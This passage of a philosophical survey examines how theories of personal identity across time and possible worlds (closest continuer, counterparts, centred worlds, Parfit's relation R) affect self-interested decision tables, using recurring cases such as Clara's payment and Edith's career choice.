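Some who hold the view, including Richard Swinburne, believe that each of us has an immaterial soul. They could write "y has x's soul", but this would help Clara only if she could find out where a soul had gone. Parfit points out that one can believe in the further fact without believing in souls. On either version of the view, memory and a continuous body are evidence that someone has survived, but do not guarantee it.

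### The closest continuer

Robert Nozick (1981) proposed comparing the candidates:

*x now is y later if and only if y continues x closely enough, and more closely than anything else does at that time.*

Something continues x if its qualities resemble x's and come from them. Both mental and bodily qualities can count, so whether a later person is x depends on how much weight each kind receives. It can also depend on who else exists. Someone with Clara's body and none of her memories might be Clara if there is no better candidate, but not if another woman has Clara's brain. Slors (2004), in *The Closest Continuer View Revisited*, defends Nozick's view as a genuine metaphysical theory and argues against the reading, which such cases might suggest, that "person" is just a practical label we give to the best candidate.

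### One payment in four cases

Clara's $150 may go to any of the following people:

- *Ordinary ageing.* Clara lives through a normal year, and the woman at her address collects the money.
- *Total amnesia.* An illness permanently destroys all her memories but leaves her temperament and skills. The woman who comes out of hospital collects.
- *Teletransportation.* Clara goes through a machine like Pre's, but it makes only one duplicate, on Mars. The duplicate collects.
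- *Brain transplant.* Surgeons put her brain into the head of a woman called Joan, after destroying Joan's own brain. The woman who wakes up with Joan's body collects.

| Is the recipient Clara? | Ordinary ageing | Total amnesia | Teletransportation | Brain transplant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Yes | No | Yes, if copied memories count | Yes |
| Psychological continuity | Yes | Yes, if temperament and skills are enough | Yes, if any cause will do | Yes |
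| Living organism | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Further fact | Almost certainly | Probably | Unknown | Unknown |
| Closest continuer | Yes | Yes, if she is close enough | Yes, if the duplicate is close enough | Yes, unless the body counts for more |

All the theories agree about ordinary ageing, so nobody needs to choose between them to decide about a pension. They disagree about cases like the transplant. The woman who collects afterwards will remember being Clara and will be glad if Clara paid. But if the organism theory is right, she is Joan with a new brain, so it was Joan who had a selfish reason to pay.

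Nothing that happens next year will show which theory is right. Mandik (2015), in *Metaphysical Daring as a Posthuman Survival Strategy*, notes that both sides in the teletransportation dispute agree on how the duplicate will behave. She can do whatever the traveller could do, and she will answer every question in the words the traveller would have used. Her gratitude for the $150 is therefore no evidence that she is Clara. Mandik treats using such a machine as a gamble, and Clara can treat her payment the same way. If she thinks there is a 50% chance that the duplicate will be her, paying has an expected value of 0.5 × 150 − 100 = −$25, and she should keep her money. If the price were $60, the expected value would be $15.

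This calculation assumes that there is a right answer and that Clara assigns it some probability. A teletransportation problem that mentions only "my" payoff, without a theory or a probability, is underspecified because the recommended act differs between rows of the table.

### Persons as wholes and persons as stages

These theories concern which later person is Clara, which is a separate question from what kind of thing she is. Two answers to the second question matter for choice, and both use person-stages.

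David Lewis held that a person is a whole made up of stages, as a football match is made up of its two halves. When Clara says "I", she refers to the whole. "I will collect $150" is true if the whole includes a later stage that collects it.

Sider (2018), in *Asymmetric personal identity*, defends *temporal counterpart theory*, on which Clara is just her present stage. Later stages that stand in the right relation to her are her *temporal counterparts*, and they make statements about her future true:

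*"x will be F" is true if and only if some later temporal counterpart of x is F.*

The rule for the past is similar. Sider can truly say that he was once four feet tall, because an earlier counterpart of his was that tall, even though the stage who is speaking never was.

Either account can be combined with a psychological or bodily theory, which determines which stages belong together or count as counterparts. In ordinary ageing, Clara will collect the money on both accounts. On Lewis's account, the same whole pays and collects, while on Sider's, one stage pays and a numerically distinct stage collects. A chooser can therefore be a single stage and still have something to gain next year, if she has a counterpart then.

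If a person is a whole made up of stages at different times, it can be unclear who is choosing. When Clara steps into the teletransporter, her present stage belongs both to a whole that ends there and to a longer one that includes the duplicate. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that if there really are so many wholes, "I" probably does not refer to just one of them.

### One procedure described twice

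Thought experiments are the usual way to choose between these theories. Williams (1970), in *The Self and the Future*, gives a reason to distrust them. Two people, A and B, enter a machine that extracts the information from each brain and puts it into the other. To avoid prejudging who is who, Williams calls the people who come out the *A-body-person* and the *B-body-person*. An experimenter will then give one of them $100,000 and torture the other. A must say beforehand, on purely selfish grounds, who should get which:

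| | A will be the A-body-person | A will be the B-body-person |
|---|---|---|
| Money to the A-body-person, torture to the B-body-person | $100,000 | Torture |
| Money to the B-body-person, torture to the A-body-person | Torture | $100,000 |

Williams first describes the procedure from the outside. Suppose A asks for the money to go to the B-body-person, and the experimenter does the opposite. The B-body-person has A's memories, so he will complain that this is not what he chose. Suppose instead that A asks for the money to go to the A-body-person, and the experimenter agrees. The B-body-person will remember choosing this and regret it. In both cases A seems to have changed bodies, which makes the bottom row the sensible choice.

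Williams then retells the story in the first person, from A's side. Someone who has me in his power announces that he will torture me tomorrow. He adds that by then I will have forgotten this announcement and everything else I now remember, and will instead have apparent memories copied from another person's brain. It still seems right to be afraid, because people can suffer pain whatever they believe about their past. The procedure is the same as before, but now the top row looks sensible.

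Williams builds up to the exchange in six steps to find out where the fear should stop. In each case, the A-body-person is then tortured.

1. A loses all his memories.
2. His character changes as well.
3. He also acquires fictitious memories.
4. His new character and memories fit a real person, B.
5. They come from B's brain, and B is unharmed.
6. B's brain receives A's character and memories in return.

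A clearly has reason to fear the torture in case 1, and no later step seems to remove that reason. The last step affects B's body or brain, but not A's.

A supporter of Nozick's theory can say that the A-body-person is A in case 5, for lack of a better candidate, but not in case 6. Williams rejected a reply of this kind eleven years before Nozick's book. He argues that such a reply might suit lawyers who have to award a disputed property to somebody, but that it cannot make sense of A's fear. The men tortured in cases 5 and 6 are exactly alike, and A can hardly stop being afraid because of what will happen to B. Williams says he does not know which option would be wise. He tentatively suggests that A should choose to have the pain go to the B-body-person, but calls this risky.

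The description from outside is persuasive because of what people say after the procedure, but such remarks are weak evidence, as in the case of Clara's duplicate. Williams observes that the A-body-person might make the same remarks in case 4, where his apparent memories match B's life but have no causal connection with it.

The description from inside has a flaw too. Ninan (2021), in *Williams on the self and the future*, adds a third version, in which the man in charge tells me that I will wake up in an unfamiliar body with all my memories, and that he will then torture me. This is just as easy to imagine and just as frightening, but now I go where my memories go. So imagining the procedure from inside does not favour the body. It seems to show that I could either stay in my body or leave it, although the physical and psychological facts are the same in both cases. Both are possible only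 if identity is something beyond those facts, as Butler thought. Ninan does not conclude that Butler was right, because the description from outside still counts against Butler's view.

Ninan also reports that Carol Rovane and Tamar Szabó Gendler conclude that our judgements about such cases are unreliable, and that Sider has argued that nothing settles whether identity follows the mind or the body. On any of these readings, A cannot fill in the table by imagining the torture, because the story's use of "you" already presupposes which column he is in.

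### Identity that holds only looking back

Sider's own example is a version of Walter Mitty, the daydreamer in James Thurber's short story. By day, this Mitty leads a dull suburban life and dreams of being a caped crime-fighter. Every night he gets out of bed and actually fights crime. Nighttime Mitty remembers the days and the earlier nights, but Daytime Mitty doesn't remember the nights or know that they happen.

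Sider judges that Nighttime Mitty *was* Daytime Mitty, since he remembers the day as his own and can properly regret what he did in it, but that Daytime Mitty *will not be* Nighttime Mitty. Although Daytime Mitty wants most of all to fight crime, he would think of Nighttime Mitty as a lucky stranger using his body if someone told him the whole story. Locke had imagined one consciousness acting in a body by day and another by night, and he counted them as two persons. Neither of Locke's persons remembers the other, while Nighttime Mitty remembers Daytime Mitty's life but not the other way round.

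Sider's explanation is that several relations normally tie us to ourselves at other times, and each works in one direction. Memory gives a later person reason to identify with an earlier one, while anticipation and intention give an earlier person reason to identify with a later one. A person's story of their own life also gives a reason, but only to that person. In ordinary life these relations occur together, but Mitty has only the backward-looking ones.

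Numerical identity cannot hold in one direction only, because if x is y, then y is x. Sider's temporal counterparts avoid the contradiction, since a daytime stage can be a counterpart of a nighttime stage without the reverse being true. Lewis's wholes do not allow this asymmetry. If Nighttime Mitty was Daytime Mitty, some whole person includes stages of both, and then "I will fight crime tonight" cannot be simply false when Daytime Mitty says it. A drawback of Sider's solution is that Nighttime Mitty can truly say, "I am fighting crime, but it was once the case that I would never fight crime."

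Suppose Daytime Mitty can pay $100 so that Nighttime Mitty gets $150 tonight, all of which he will spend before dawn. Nighttime Mitty will truthfully say that he paid for this himself. If Sider is right, Daytime Mitty still had no selfish reason to pay. In that case, even if a recipient's later judgement that "I chose well" is true, it does not show that the chooser stood to gain.

The intuition that Daytime Mitty has no stake in the night is less secure than the intuition about looking back. Sider discusses an objection from Elizabeth Harman, who imagines that Mitty dies at dawn after his first adventure. In that case, it seems plain the evening before that he will fight crime that night. Sider agrees, but replies that his own story is different because the adventures repeat many times. But then whether Mitty gains from tonight's $150 depends partly on what happens on other nights, which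 is surprising in the same way as Nozick's view that identity can depend on third parties.

Sider also thinks that Daytime Mitty would not fear Nighttime Mitty's torture for long, because he would wake each morning with no memory of pain. Williams's captive, however, remains afraid although he expects to lose all his memories. Fading fear is poor evidence that Nighttime Mitty is someone else, since people can get used to things that happen to them. Sider directs his argument at those who already favour a psychological theory, and an animalist can reject it from the start. Daytime and Nighttime Mitty are one organism, so if the organism theory is right, the man who paid for the $150 also receives it.

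## Finding the agent in other possible worlds

Clara had to find herself among people at different times in one world. A payoff table also requires the chooser to find herself in different possible worlds, at most one of which is actual. Suppose Edith, who is eighteen, must choose between entering a convent and joining the navy, and cares only about how good her own life will be. She thinks it 60% likely that she has a vocation, meaning a settled temperament that suits convent life.

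| | Edith has a vocation | Edith has no vocation |
|---|---|---|
| Enter the convent | Contented nun (90) | Miserable nun (20) |
| Join the navy | Naval officer (60) | Naval officer (60) |

The convent is worth 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 20 = 62 and the navy is worth 60, so she should enter the convent.

By forty, the nun has given up ambition and most conversation, while the officer commands a frigate and has no religion. They might dislike each other if they could meet, yet the table represents each adult in its cells as Edith. If the contented nun were somebody else, and Edith entered 0 for goods that go to other people, the convent would be worth only 0.4 × 20 = 8.

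No memory or continuous body connects the nun and the officer, just as none connects the winning and losing bettors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transworld Identity* describes one way around this problem, which is to think of possible lives as branching. On this view, a playwright in another world is Bertrand Russell if his life exactly matches Russell's up to some point and then continues, in the ordinary way, into a career in the theatre.

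Branching works well for the rows of Edith's table. The nun and the officer share the first eighteen years of one girl's life, so the only remaining question is whether each is that girl grown up, which a theory of identity over time can answer. Branching works less well for the columns. If Edith has a vocation, she has it already, so the girls in the two columns differ before either chooses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the same difficulty for Russell. His childhood could surely have gone a little differently, and branching does not explain what would make the child in that other world Russell.

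### Strict identity and origins

Kripke (1980), in *Naming and Necessity*, thinks it is a mistake to look for a test that identifies a person in another possible world. Possible worlds, he writes, are "stipulated, not discovered by powerful telescopes". He rejects the tempting picture of another world as a foreign country that we observe from a distance, where we can see what people are like but not who they are. Someone who asks whether Richard Nixon might have lost the 1968 election is asking about Nixon. The description of the imagined situation specifies that the loser is Nixon, so we need not first find a man who looks like him. In the same way, Edith can simply write "I am a contented nun" in her table.

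She can stipulate only what is possible. Kripke holds that no human being could have had different parents, a thesis called the *necessity of origin*. On this view, Edith could have been a nun, a sailor or a thief, but not the child of a different couple. Having the same parents is necessary for being Edith but not sufficient, since siblings share parents, and identical twins even come from the same sperm and egg.

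Kripke's thesis causes trouble when someone is uncertain about her own origin. Suppose Edith is deciding whether to buy health insurance and does not know which of two men is her father. One of them has a hereditary illness, so her decision table needs a column for each man. If Kripke is right, one column describes something that could not have been true of her, but she cannot tell which, so she would be foolish to give either a probability of zero. The columns of a sensible table therefore cannot all be worlds where Edith exists.

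### Adam and Noah exchange lives

Strict identity may also allow too much. Chisholm (1967), in *Identity through Possible Worlds*, starts with the biblical Adam, who lived for 930 years, and Noah, who lived for 950. Adam could presumably have lived a year longer and Noah a year less, so there is a possible world where they live for 931 and 949 years. A similar step leads to a world with lifespans of 932 and 948. After twenty steps they have exchanged ages. Further steps exchange the letters of their names, and then all their other properties.

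The series ends in a world that seems exactly like ours, except that Noah eats the forbidden fruit and Adam builds the ark. No single step looks big enough to turn either man into someone else, and identity is transitive, so Adam must still be Adam at the end. Chisholm asks whether God could have had a sufficient reason to create one of these worlds and not the other.

A selfish chooser could have an excellent reason to prefer one of two worlds even if the same general facts hold in both. If Edith and a queen exchanged their entire lives, Edith would gain a palace, but a historian who knew every general fact about the worlds before and after the exchange could find no difference between them. If such exchanges are possible, even a complete description of a world in general terms does not determine Edith's payoff.

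Chisholm saw only one way to keep identity across worlds and avoid the exchange. Each individual would need essential properties that nothing else could have, and Adam would lose his somewhere along the series. But Chisholm could not see how to identify these properties. Being the first man and having a name that begins with "A" are both candidates, but it seems Adam could have lacked either.

The necessity of origin is a better candidate. If Noah could not have existed without his parents, he could never have taken over Adam's whole life, because Adam had no parents. Origins also distinguish Edith from the queen, but they would not distinguish her from an identical twin. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nobody seems to have argued that every kind of thing has a distinctive essence, and the usual view is that strict identity across worlds requires accepting that some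 worlds differ only in who is who.

### Counterparts

David Lewis avoided the exchange by giving up identity across worlds. According to Lewis (1968), in *Counterpart Theory and Quantified Modal Logic*, each person exists in only one world but may have *counterparts* in others:

*y is a counterpart of x in world w if and only if y resembles x closely enough in important respects, and nothing else in w resembles x more closely.*

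Edith might have been a nun if and only if one of her counterparts is a nun. In the last world of Chisholm's series, the man who eats the fruit and lives for 930 years resembles Adam most. He is therefore Adam's counterpart, even though tracing him back through the series leads to Noah. Many small differences can add up to a large one, so a counterpart of a counterpart of Adam need not be a counterpart of Adam.

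Another difference between resemblance and identity affects payoffs. Lewis points out that someone can have two counterparts in a world containing twins who resemble them equally, and none in a world where nobody is much like them. Suppose Edith joins the navy, and later asks how her life would have gone if the embryo she came from had split and both twins had entered the convent. One twin is a contented nun (90), the other is miserable (20), and they resemble Edith equally. Both are ways her life could have gone, and the theory gives no basis for choosing between them. Compared with her actual 60, she would have been better off as one twin and worse off as the other. The question "Would that have been better for me?" is underspecified unless she adds a rule, such as averaging the two payoffs.

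The kinds of resemblance that matter can also vary. Lewis (1971), in *Counterparts of Persons and Their Bodies*, argues that someone has different counterparts when regarded as a person and when regarded as a body. If someone points at himself and asks "Might this have been an orangutan?", the answer may depend on whether he means the person or the body. How much each kind of resemblance counts is partly vague. If character counts heavily, a woman who has been gentle and devout from childhood may not be a counterpart of the officer.

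Kripke's best-known objection to counterpart theory concerns Hubert Humphrey, who lost the 1968 election to Nixon. Kripke writes in *Naming and Necessity* that Humphrey probably "could not care less" whether someone else would have won in another possible world, however much that person resembled him. Lewis can reply that the counterpart's victory makes it true that Humphrey himself might have won. Sider writes in *Beyond the Humphrey Objection* (2006) that philosophers no longer regard Kripke's remarks as decisive, although the theory faces newer objections.

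The reply explains how "I might have won" can be true, but it does not fully explain why a selfish person should care. Suppose a possible good counts as Edith's because of a resemblance, and which resemblance matters depends on whether we are talking about persons or bodies. Then what she stands to gain seems to change with what we are talking about.

### Worlds with a marked individual

Finding an uncertain chooser in other possible worlds often requires neither strict identity nor resemblance. John Perry described an amnesiac, Rudolf Lingens, who is lost in the library at Stanford. Lingens can read everything about the library, and even a biography of himself, without realising who or where he is. Lewis (1979) turns this into a decision problem in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*. Lingens learns that one lost amnesiac is in the Stanford library and must go downstairs to get out, while another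 is in Harvard's Widener library and must go upstairs. He works out that he is one of them.

| | I am the amnesiac at Stanford | I am the amnesiac at Harvard |
|---|---|---|
| Go down | I get out | I stay lost |
| Go up | I stay lost | I get out |

If he thinks it 70% likely that he is at Stanford, he should go down. But the two columns do not represent different worlds. Both amnesiacs exist in the same world, about 3,000 miles apart, so a column cannot be just a set of possible worlds. It has to be a set of *centred worlds*, each consisting of a world w and one marked inhabitant i, who is "me". The formula for expected utility hardly changes:

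U(a) = Σ P(w,i) u(a,w,i)

The sum now runs over pairs of a world and an inhabitant. Lewis credits the idea of centred worlds to W. V. Quine, who used it to describe a cat that wants to escape from a dog by getting onto a roof. In a world with many similar cats, some on roofs and some in dogs' jaws, the cat wants to be one of the cats on a roof.

A want of this kind is a *self-locating preference*, a preference about what happens to me that a description of a world can't express without marking a point of view. Lewis illustrates it with two gods who know every fact about their world, but neither knows which god he is. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws thunderbolts. Each is pleased with the world as it is and does not mind which god he is. If one of them began to want to be the god with the manna, he would have a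 new desire without wanting the world to be any different.

Marking an individual also solves the problem of Edith's father. Another of Perry's characters, the mad Heimson, believes he is David Hume. Lewis says that there is no world where Heimson is Hume, but that Heimson can still ascribe to himself the property of being Hume, which Hume had. Similarly, each of Edith's columns can consist of worlds with a marked woman who has all of Edith's present evidence and is the daughter of one of the two men. Edith can give both columns a probability without asking whether the marked women are strictly identical to her. The same method works for the girls with and without a vocation.

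In these cases the chooser marks anyone she might be, given her evidence. But her evidence cannot determine whom to mark in a world she knows is not actual. A forty-year-old officer who thinks about the life she would have had in the convent needs some other reason to call that nun "me". So does anyone who is asked to pay for the sake of a world where a coin landed the other way.

### Imagining oneself otherwise

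The officer might try to settle the matter by imagining the nun's life from the inside, but people can do this with almost anyone's life. Bernard Williams found it easy to imagine being Napoleon but wrote that he could not understand "what it would be for me to have been Napoleon". This is puzzling, as Ninan explains in *Imagination and the Self*, because we seem to learn what is possible partly by finding out what we can imagine. If so, the exercise appears to show that any of us could have been Napoleon.

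One solution, which Ninan attributes to François Recanati, is that in such cases we imagine having a property. Someone who imagines being Napoleon at Austerlitz imagines having the property of being Napoleon there, while someone who imagines the battle from outside imagines only being in a world where Napoleon is at Austerlitz, a property many people had. Recanati concludes that imagining being Napoleon is evidence only that Napoleon could have been Napoleon. Ninan has some sympathy with the simpler view that we really do imagine being identical to Napoleon.

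On Recanati's account, imagining the nun's contentment shows that the nun could be content, but not that she would be Edith. Even if he is wrong, this exercise cannot pick out Edith's own possible lives, because it would work equally well for Napoleon's life.

Ninan (2012) argues in *Counterfactual attitudes and multi-centered worlds* that representing imagining, dreaming and wishing requires possible worlds with several marked individuals, each representing someone the imaginer is acquainted with. Suppose Edith imagines a world where she and her sister Agnes have each other's looks, character and career. One mark shows which woman in that world is Edith, but if there are several other women, a second mark is needed to show which of them is Agnes. If Edith cares how well Agnes does, she needs both marks to judge how good the imagined outcome would be.

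### Is being the same person enough?

Suppose the nun and the officer are strictly identical, with the same parents and the same childhood. Velleman argues in *Persons in Prospect* that even strict identity is not enough for self-concern. He decided to go to graduate school in 1978 and became a philosopher, but he might have become a freelance writer instead. He grants that the writer in that other world is David Velleman, and calls the writer his *identical*. But he denies that the writer is one of his *selves*, the people for whom he can have first-personal concern.

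Velleman holds that what matters is a causal channel for first-person thoughts. When he remembers an outing from his childhood, he thinks of the child as "me" without specifying which child he means, because the memory comes from that child's own experience. When he thinks "I will take my grandchildren there", he expects somebody to remember the thought later and take the "I" to mean himself. He compares this to a message in a bottle addressed to "you", meaning whoever finds it. No thought can pass from the philosopher to the writer, because the only connection between them runs back to 1978 and then forward along the other path, and information cannot travel that way.

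In 1978, however, Velleman could care about both futures as his own, because either man could have ended up with the thoughts Velleman was having then. Edith is in the same position at eighteen. Whichever woman she becomes will be able to remember her present hopes, which is all that Velleman requires for a self-interested choice. At forty, the officer can envy the nun, and she can still regret choosing badly, because the girl who chose is one of her past selves. But Velleman's view implies that she is confused if she regrets not having the nun's contentment herself, because no self of hers could have had it.

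This explains how each cell can matter to the chooser even though nothing connects the people in different cells. It is less convincing about harm. If a thief empties a man's bank account, the obvious complaint is that he is now poorer than he would have been. Velleman says instead that the thief harmed the man's past self, who lost a comfortable future, and that resentment should fade as that self recedes into the past.

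Someone harmed before birth has no such past self. Suppose a careless doctor gives a pregnant woman a drug that blinds her unborn child. Without the drug, the same child would have been able to see. On Velleman's account, the child has no complaint on her own behalf, because she never had an earlier self who could look forward to seeing. He accepts this consequence and bases our duties to future people on respect for their humanity. But the child's complaint seems intelligible. She is comparing her life with the one she would otherwise have had, and it is hard to see why that should require a channel between the two.

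The captive in Williams's story fears tomorrow's torture even though he expects the victim to remember none of his present thoughts. If his fear is reasonable, self-concern does not need Velleman's channel, even within a single world.

### Which traits may vary?

Whether someone could have been different in a given way therefore depends on which relation connects a person to their possible lives. The table compares three such relations from Edith's point of view at eighteen. In the last column, she knows how her life has gone so far.

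| Could this have been Edith? | Necessity of origin | Resemblance as a person | Channel for first-person thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A woman who takes up a different career after today | Not ruled out | Yes, if she stays similar enough | Yes |
| Someone with a different character from childhood on | Not ruled out | Depends on how much character counts | No, the lives have already diverged |
| Someone with different parents | Ruled out | Yes, if the rest is similar enough | No |
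| Someone who has always followed a different decision rule | Not ruled out | Depends on how much the rule counts | No, the lives have already diverged |

The row about decision rules matters for problems like Newcomb's. Someone who takes both boxes may wonder how she would have done as a one-boxer, and whether that one-boxer would have been her.

A rule of this kind does not seem essential to a person. A student who switches to taking one box after reading a persuasive article is still the same student. If the rule can change during her life, it could presumably have been different from the start. Lewis leaves open how many counterpart relations there are, so we could still make the rule essential to her in a special sense. We could add "regarded as an agent" to "regarded as a person" and "regarded as a body", and make this new relation depend almost entirely on how someone decides. Regarded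 as an agent, the student has no counterparts who always took one box. But she wants money for herself as a person, and she would still own her savings after changing her mind about decision theory.

### Supposing that one decides differently

Functional decision theory (FDT) evaluates options by supposing that the mathematical function behind a decision gives one output or another. But the function's output for a given input is as necessary as the sum of 7 and 5, so supposing a different output describes no possible world. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, suggests supposing instead that "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in the present decision problem". Some possible agents do choose A, so this supposition is contingent, and a set of centred worlds can represent it.

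Schwarz has several worries about the impossible version. When mathematicians suppose something false to refute it, they accept whatever follows, including contradictions. By that standard, if the function gave another output, Newcomb's opaque box would be both full and empty. An agent who remains certain of basic arithmetic also cannot assign coherent probabilities under a supposition that arithmetic refutes. It is also unclear whether the function would still give its actual outputs for other problems. A defender of FDT can answer that only some consequences should follow from the supposition, but then needs a rule for which ones. Yudkowsky and Soares leave the choice of rule as an open question.

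In Newcomb's problem the two suppositions favour the same act. If I were the kind of agent who takes one box, a predictor who had studied me would probably have expected me to do so and put in the million. The two suppositions favour different acts in the Prisoner's Dilemma with the earlier payoffs, where a lone cooperator gets nothing. Suppose the other player is a stranger who happens to compute the same function as I do, and that this function's actual output is "defect".

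| | If the function gave this output | If I were the kind of agent who does this |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | $3 | $0 |
| Defect | $1 | $1 |

FDT's supposition changes both players at once, so cooperating looks better, while Schwarz's supposition changes only the marked individual. If nothing about the stranger depends on what kind of agent I am, the stranger still defects, and I should defect too. The wider reach of FDT's supposition has odd effects in other cases, including one where it extends to whether the agent's father chose to have children.

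Schwarz's version makes the supposition possible but does not settle who benefits. While I am unsure what kind of agent I am, my evidence allows me to mark a one-boxer as "me" and count her million as a possible gain of mine. But Schwarz notes that Yudkowsky and Soares assume that an agent who follows FDT is certain that she follows it. Someone equally certain that she is a two-boxer needs another reason to count the one-boxer's million as her own. Strict identity or resemblance could provide one, but on Velleman's view there is none, because her life and the one-boxer's have already diverged. FDT's own supposition does not raise this question, since it changes the mathematics and leaves the agent as she is.

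## How much weight to give a later self

Suppose Clara has concluded that the woman who collects the money next year will be her. She no longer needs to assign that a probability, but she still has to decide how much next year's gain counts today. This time she can pay $100 now and receive $180 in a year. If she counts a dollar for her later self as fully as a dollar now, paying gains her $80. If she gives her later self a weight of 0.5, the $180 is worth 0.5 × $180 = $90 to her now, so she should keep her $100. Paying is worthwhile only if the weight is above 100/180, or about 0.56.

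### The self-interest theory

According to the *self-interest theory*, each person has most reason to do what would be best for their own life as a whole. Under this theory, a good counts the same no matter when in life it comes, so every later self has a weight of 1 and Clara should pay.

Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, traces the argument for equal weights to Plato's *Protagoras*, where Socrates says that an immediate pleasure and a distant one can differ only in how much pleasure they contain. A distant pleasure seems smaller, just as a distant object does, and a sensible person corrects for the illusion. On this view, preferring a good merely because it comes sooner is like preferring the £10 note in someone's right hand to the one in their left.

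The theory allows Clara to prefer money now because she might die within the year, but this explains little of our actual impatience. Pettigrew imagines someone who would rather have one block of chocolate today than two in a week, although each block adds the same amount to their utility. If the risk of death were the whole explanation, they would have to think they had at least a 50% chance of dying this week. To set such reasons aside, we can assume that Clara is certain to survive, that she cannot invest the $100, and that a dollar will buy her as much satisfaction next year as it does today.

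### What matters in survival

Parfit rejects the self-interest theory because he denies that identity is what gives Clara a reason to care about next year. Anomaly (2008), in *Personal Identity and Practical Reason*, sets out his view as an equation:

personal identity = relation R + uniqueness

Relation R consists of psychological connectedness and continuity. Uniqueness means that only one later person stands in this relation to the earlier one.

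Suppose a teletransporter produces a duplicate of Clara on Mars but also leaves the original unharmed. Two people now have relation R to the woman who stepped in, and they cannot both be her. Yet the duplicate has the same memories, plans and character as she would have had if the machine had destroyed the original, in which case the psychological theory would have counted her as Clara. She lacks only uniqueness, which depends on what happened to somebody else. Parfit thinks this is too trivial to make the difference between a future worth caring about and no future at all. So what Clara has reason to care about is relation R. (An animalist can reject this argument at the start, since the duplicate on Mars is a different organism either way.)

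Connectedness, unlike identity, comes in degrees. Each direct link, such as a memory or a lasting belief, either holds or doesn't, and connectedness is strong when many links hold. Anomaly compares it to a rope with many or few strands. Clara today is strongly connected to herself next year but only weakly connected to herself at ninety, even if an unbroken chain of memories links her to that later self.

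Parfit considers two views on whether we have reason to be specially concerned about our own futures. The *Extreme Claim* is that we have no such reason, because only a further fact of identity could provide one and there is no such fact. The *Moderate Claim* is that relation R can justify this concern. Parfit finds both defensible but prefers the Moderate Claim. He adds that if connectedness is one of the grounds for caring about a later self, it can be rational to care less when there is less connectedness.

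This answers Socrates on his own terms. Clara gives less weight to a later good because of who will enjoy it, not merely because of its date, much as she might prefer a treat to go to her closest friend rather than a stranger.

But Anomaly stresses that the Moderate Claim only permits Clara to care less, so she may still give every later self full weight. Parfit's account therefore does not determine whether she should pay the $100. It also has no formula for turning a number of lost memories into a weight such as 0.5. If all we know is that Clara is self-interested and that 70% of her present memories and plans will survive the year, her choice remains open.

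### When connections fade unevenly

The philosopher Arif Ahmed has objected that people who weight later selves by their mental connectedness to the present self can be exploited. Mental links do not all fade at the same rate. Clara will forget most of her current thoughts within an hour, but Clara a year and an hour from now will have almost as many links to her present self as Clara a year from now. If concern follows connectedness, it should fall steeply at first and then level off.

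Suppose that Clara gives a weight of 0.5 to herself one year from now and 0.4 to herself two years from now, and that her concern will follow the same pattern next year. She can have $100 in one year or $150 in two.

| | $100 in one year | $150 in two years |
|---|---|---|
| Value to Clara today | 50 | 60 |
| Value to Clara a year from now | 100 | 75 |

Today she would pay a dollar to have the $150 instead of the $100. A year from now, she would pay another dollar to switch back. She would then have the $100 she could have had from the start, less two dollars in fees. Weights that fall by the same proportion every year, such as 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, would prevent this, but there is no reason forgetting should follow such a rule.

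Pettigrew denies that rational concern must follow the same pattern every year. Someone may be more connected to their self after the birth of a child than to their self after an ordinary Tuesday. He accepts that many people's concern will follow a steady enough pattern to make them exploitable, but he does not think this makes them irrational. A person who prefers tickets for one musical in the morning, then prefers tickets for another by the afternoon, can lose money in the same way, and we do not usually call a change of taste irrational. Besides, Clara may never receive this pair of offers.

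I would put the remaining worry differently, as one about foresight.

 If Clara can predict the reversal, she already has a reason not to pay the first dollar, whatever weights she uses.

### The unity of agency

Christine Korsgaard (1989) accepts for the sake of argument that no deep fact makes Clara the same person as her later self, but denies that this affects what Clara should do. Korsgaard argues that Clara has practical reasons to regard herself as one continuing agent, and that these reasons do not depend on metaphysics.

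One reason is that most of what we care about takes time. Nobody can have a career or a friendship for only an instant, so when we choose such things, we both assume and create an agent who lasts. Korsgaard also argues that even if a series of different selves occupied Clara's body, her present self would still have to identify with a later one to make a plan, because somebody must carry it out or benefit from it. Korsgaard compares this question to free will. When we study people, we see events with causes, but when we decide, we have to treat our choices as our own. She considers both standpoints equally legitimate.

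Anomaly accepts that projects take time but points out that many take only a few weeks or months. These require an agent who lasts that long, which Parfit never denied, but they do not unify a whole life. The appeal to two standpoints also has a problem. Suppose Picasso at 75 is not the same person as Picasso at 25 from the theoretical standpoint, but is the same person from the practical standpoint. If both claims are simply true, they contradict each other. If each is true only relative to a standpoint, we have given up on saying what Picasso is really like. Korsgaard could reply that it may be useful to believe in one's own unity, but that would not make the belief true.

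Anomaly adds that practical reasoning already relies on theoretical beliefs. A passenger deciding which train to take to Brooklyn needs to know where the trains go, and does not learn this by deliberating. Facts about connectedness could inform a decision in the same way.

These criticisms don't refute all of Korsgaard's argument. If Clara is saving the $180 for a course she plans to take next year, she can hardly treat the student she will be as a stranger while making the plan. But this shows only that she must identify with that student to some extent, not that the student's dollars must count as much as her own. The argument has even less bearing on money she has no plans for.

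Simon Blackburn makes the stronger psychological claim that when we deliberate, we cannot help regarding ourselves as the same person at every future stage. Anomaly replies that one counterexample would refute this, and suggests someone newly diagnosed with Alzheimer's disease, who may well expect to be only partly connected to the later patient and plan accordingly.

Evidence about how people choose could also count against Blackburn. If people became less patient when they expected to change a great deal, their beliefs about personal change would be influencing their choices, contrary to what his claim suggests. This would not show that they chose well, since someone who thinks all impatience is irrational could say that the expectation had led them into a mistake. Failing to find the effect would not refute Parfit either, because he claims only that caring less about a later self is permissible.

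### Does a stage owe anything to later stages?

Korsgaard starts with an agent who has plans, but *perdurantists*, who agree with Lewis that a person is made up of stages, have to explain why one stage should care about another at all. *Prudence and Perdurance* argues that reasons belong to an *agent-stage*, a part of a person that lasts long enough to deliberate and act, because a whole life contains too many conflicting desires to have a single set of reasons.

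The paper discusses an *axiom of prudence*, on which every agent-stage has some reason to promote the wellbeing of each later stage of the same person. This is weaker than the self-interest theory, because it leaves open how strong the reason is. Critics argue that perdurantists cannot explain even this weaker axiom. Jeremy at 13 may not care what happens to Jeremy at 89. If his reasons come from his desires, he seems to have no reason to help the old man. If he has a special reason that does not depend on his desires, the critics say, it must come from being identical with the old man, and two stages are never identical.

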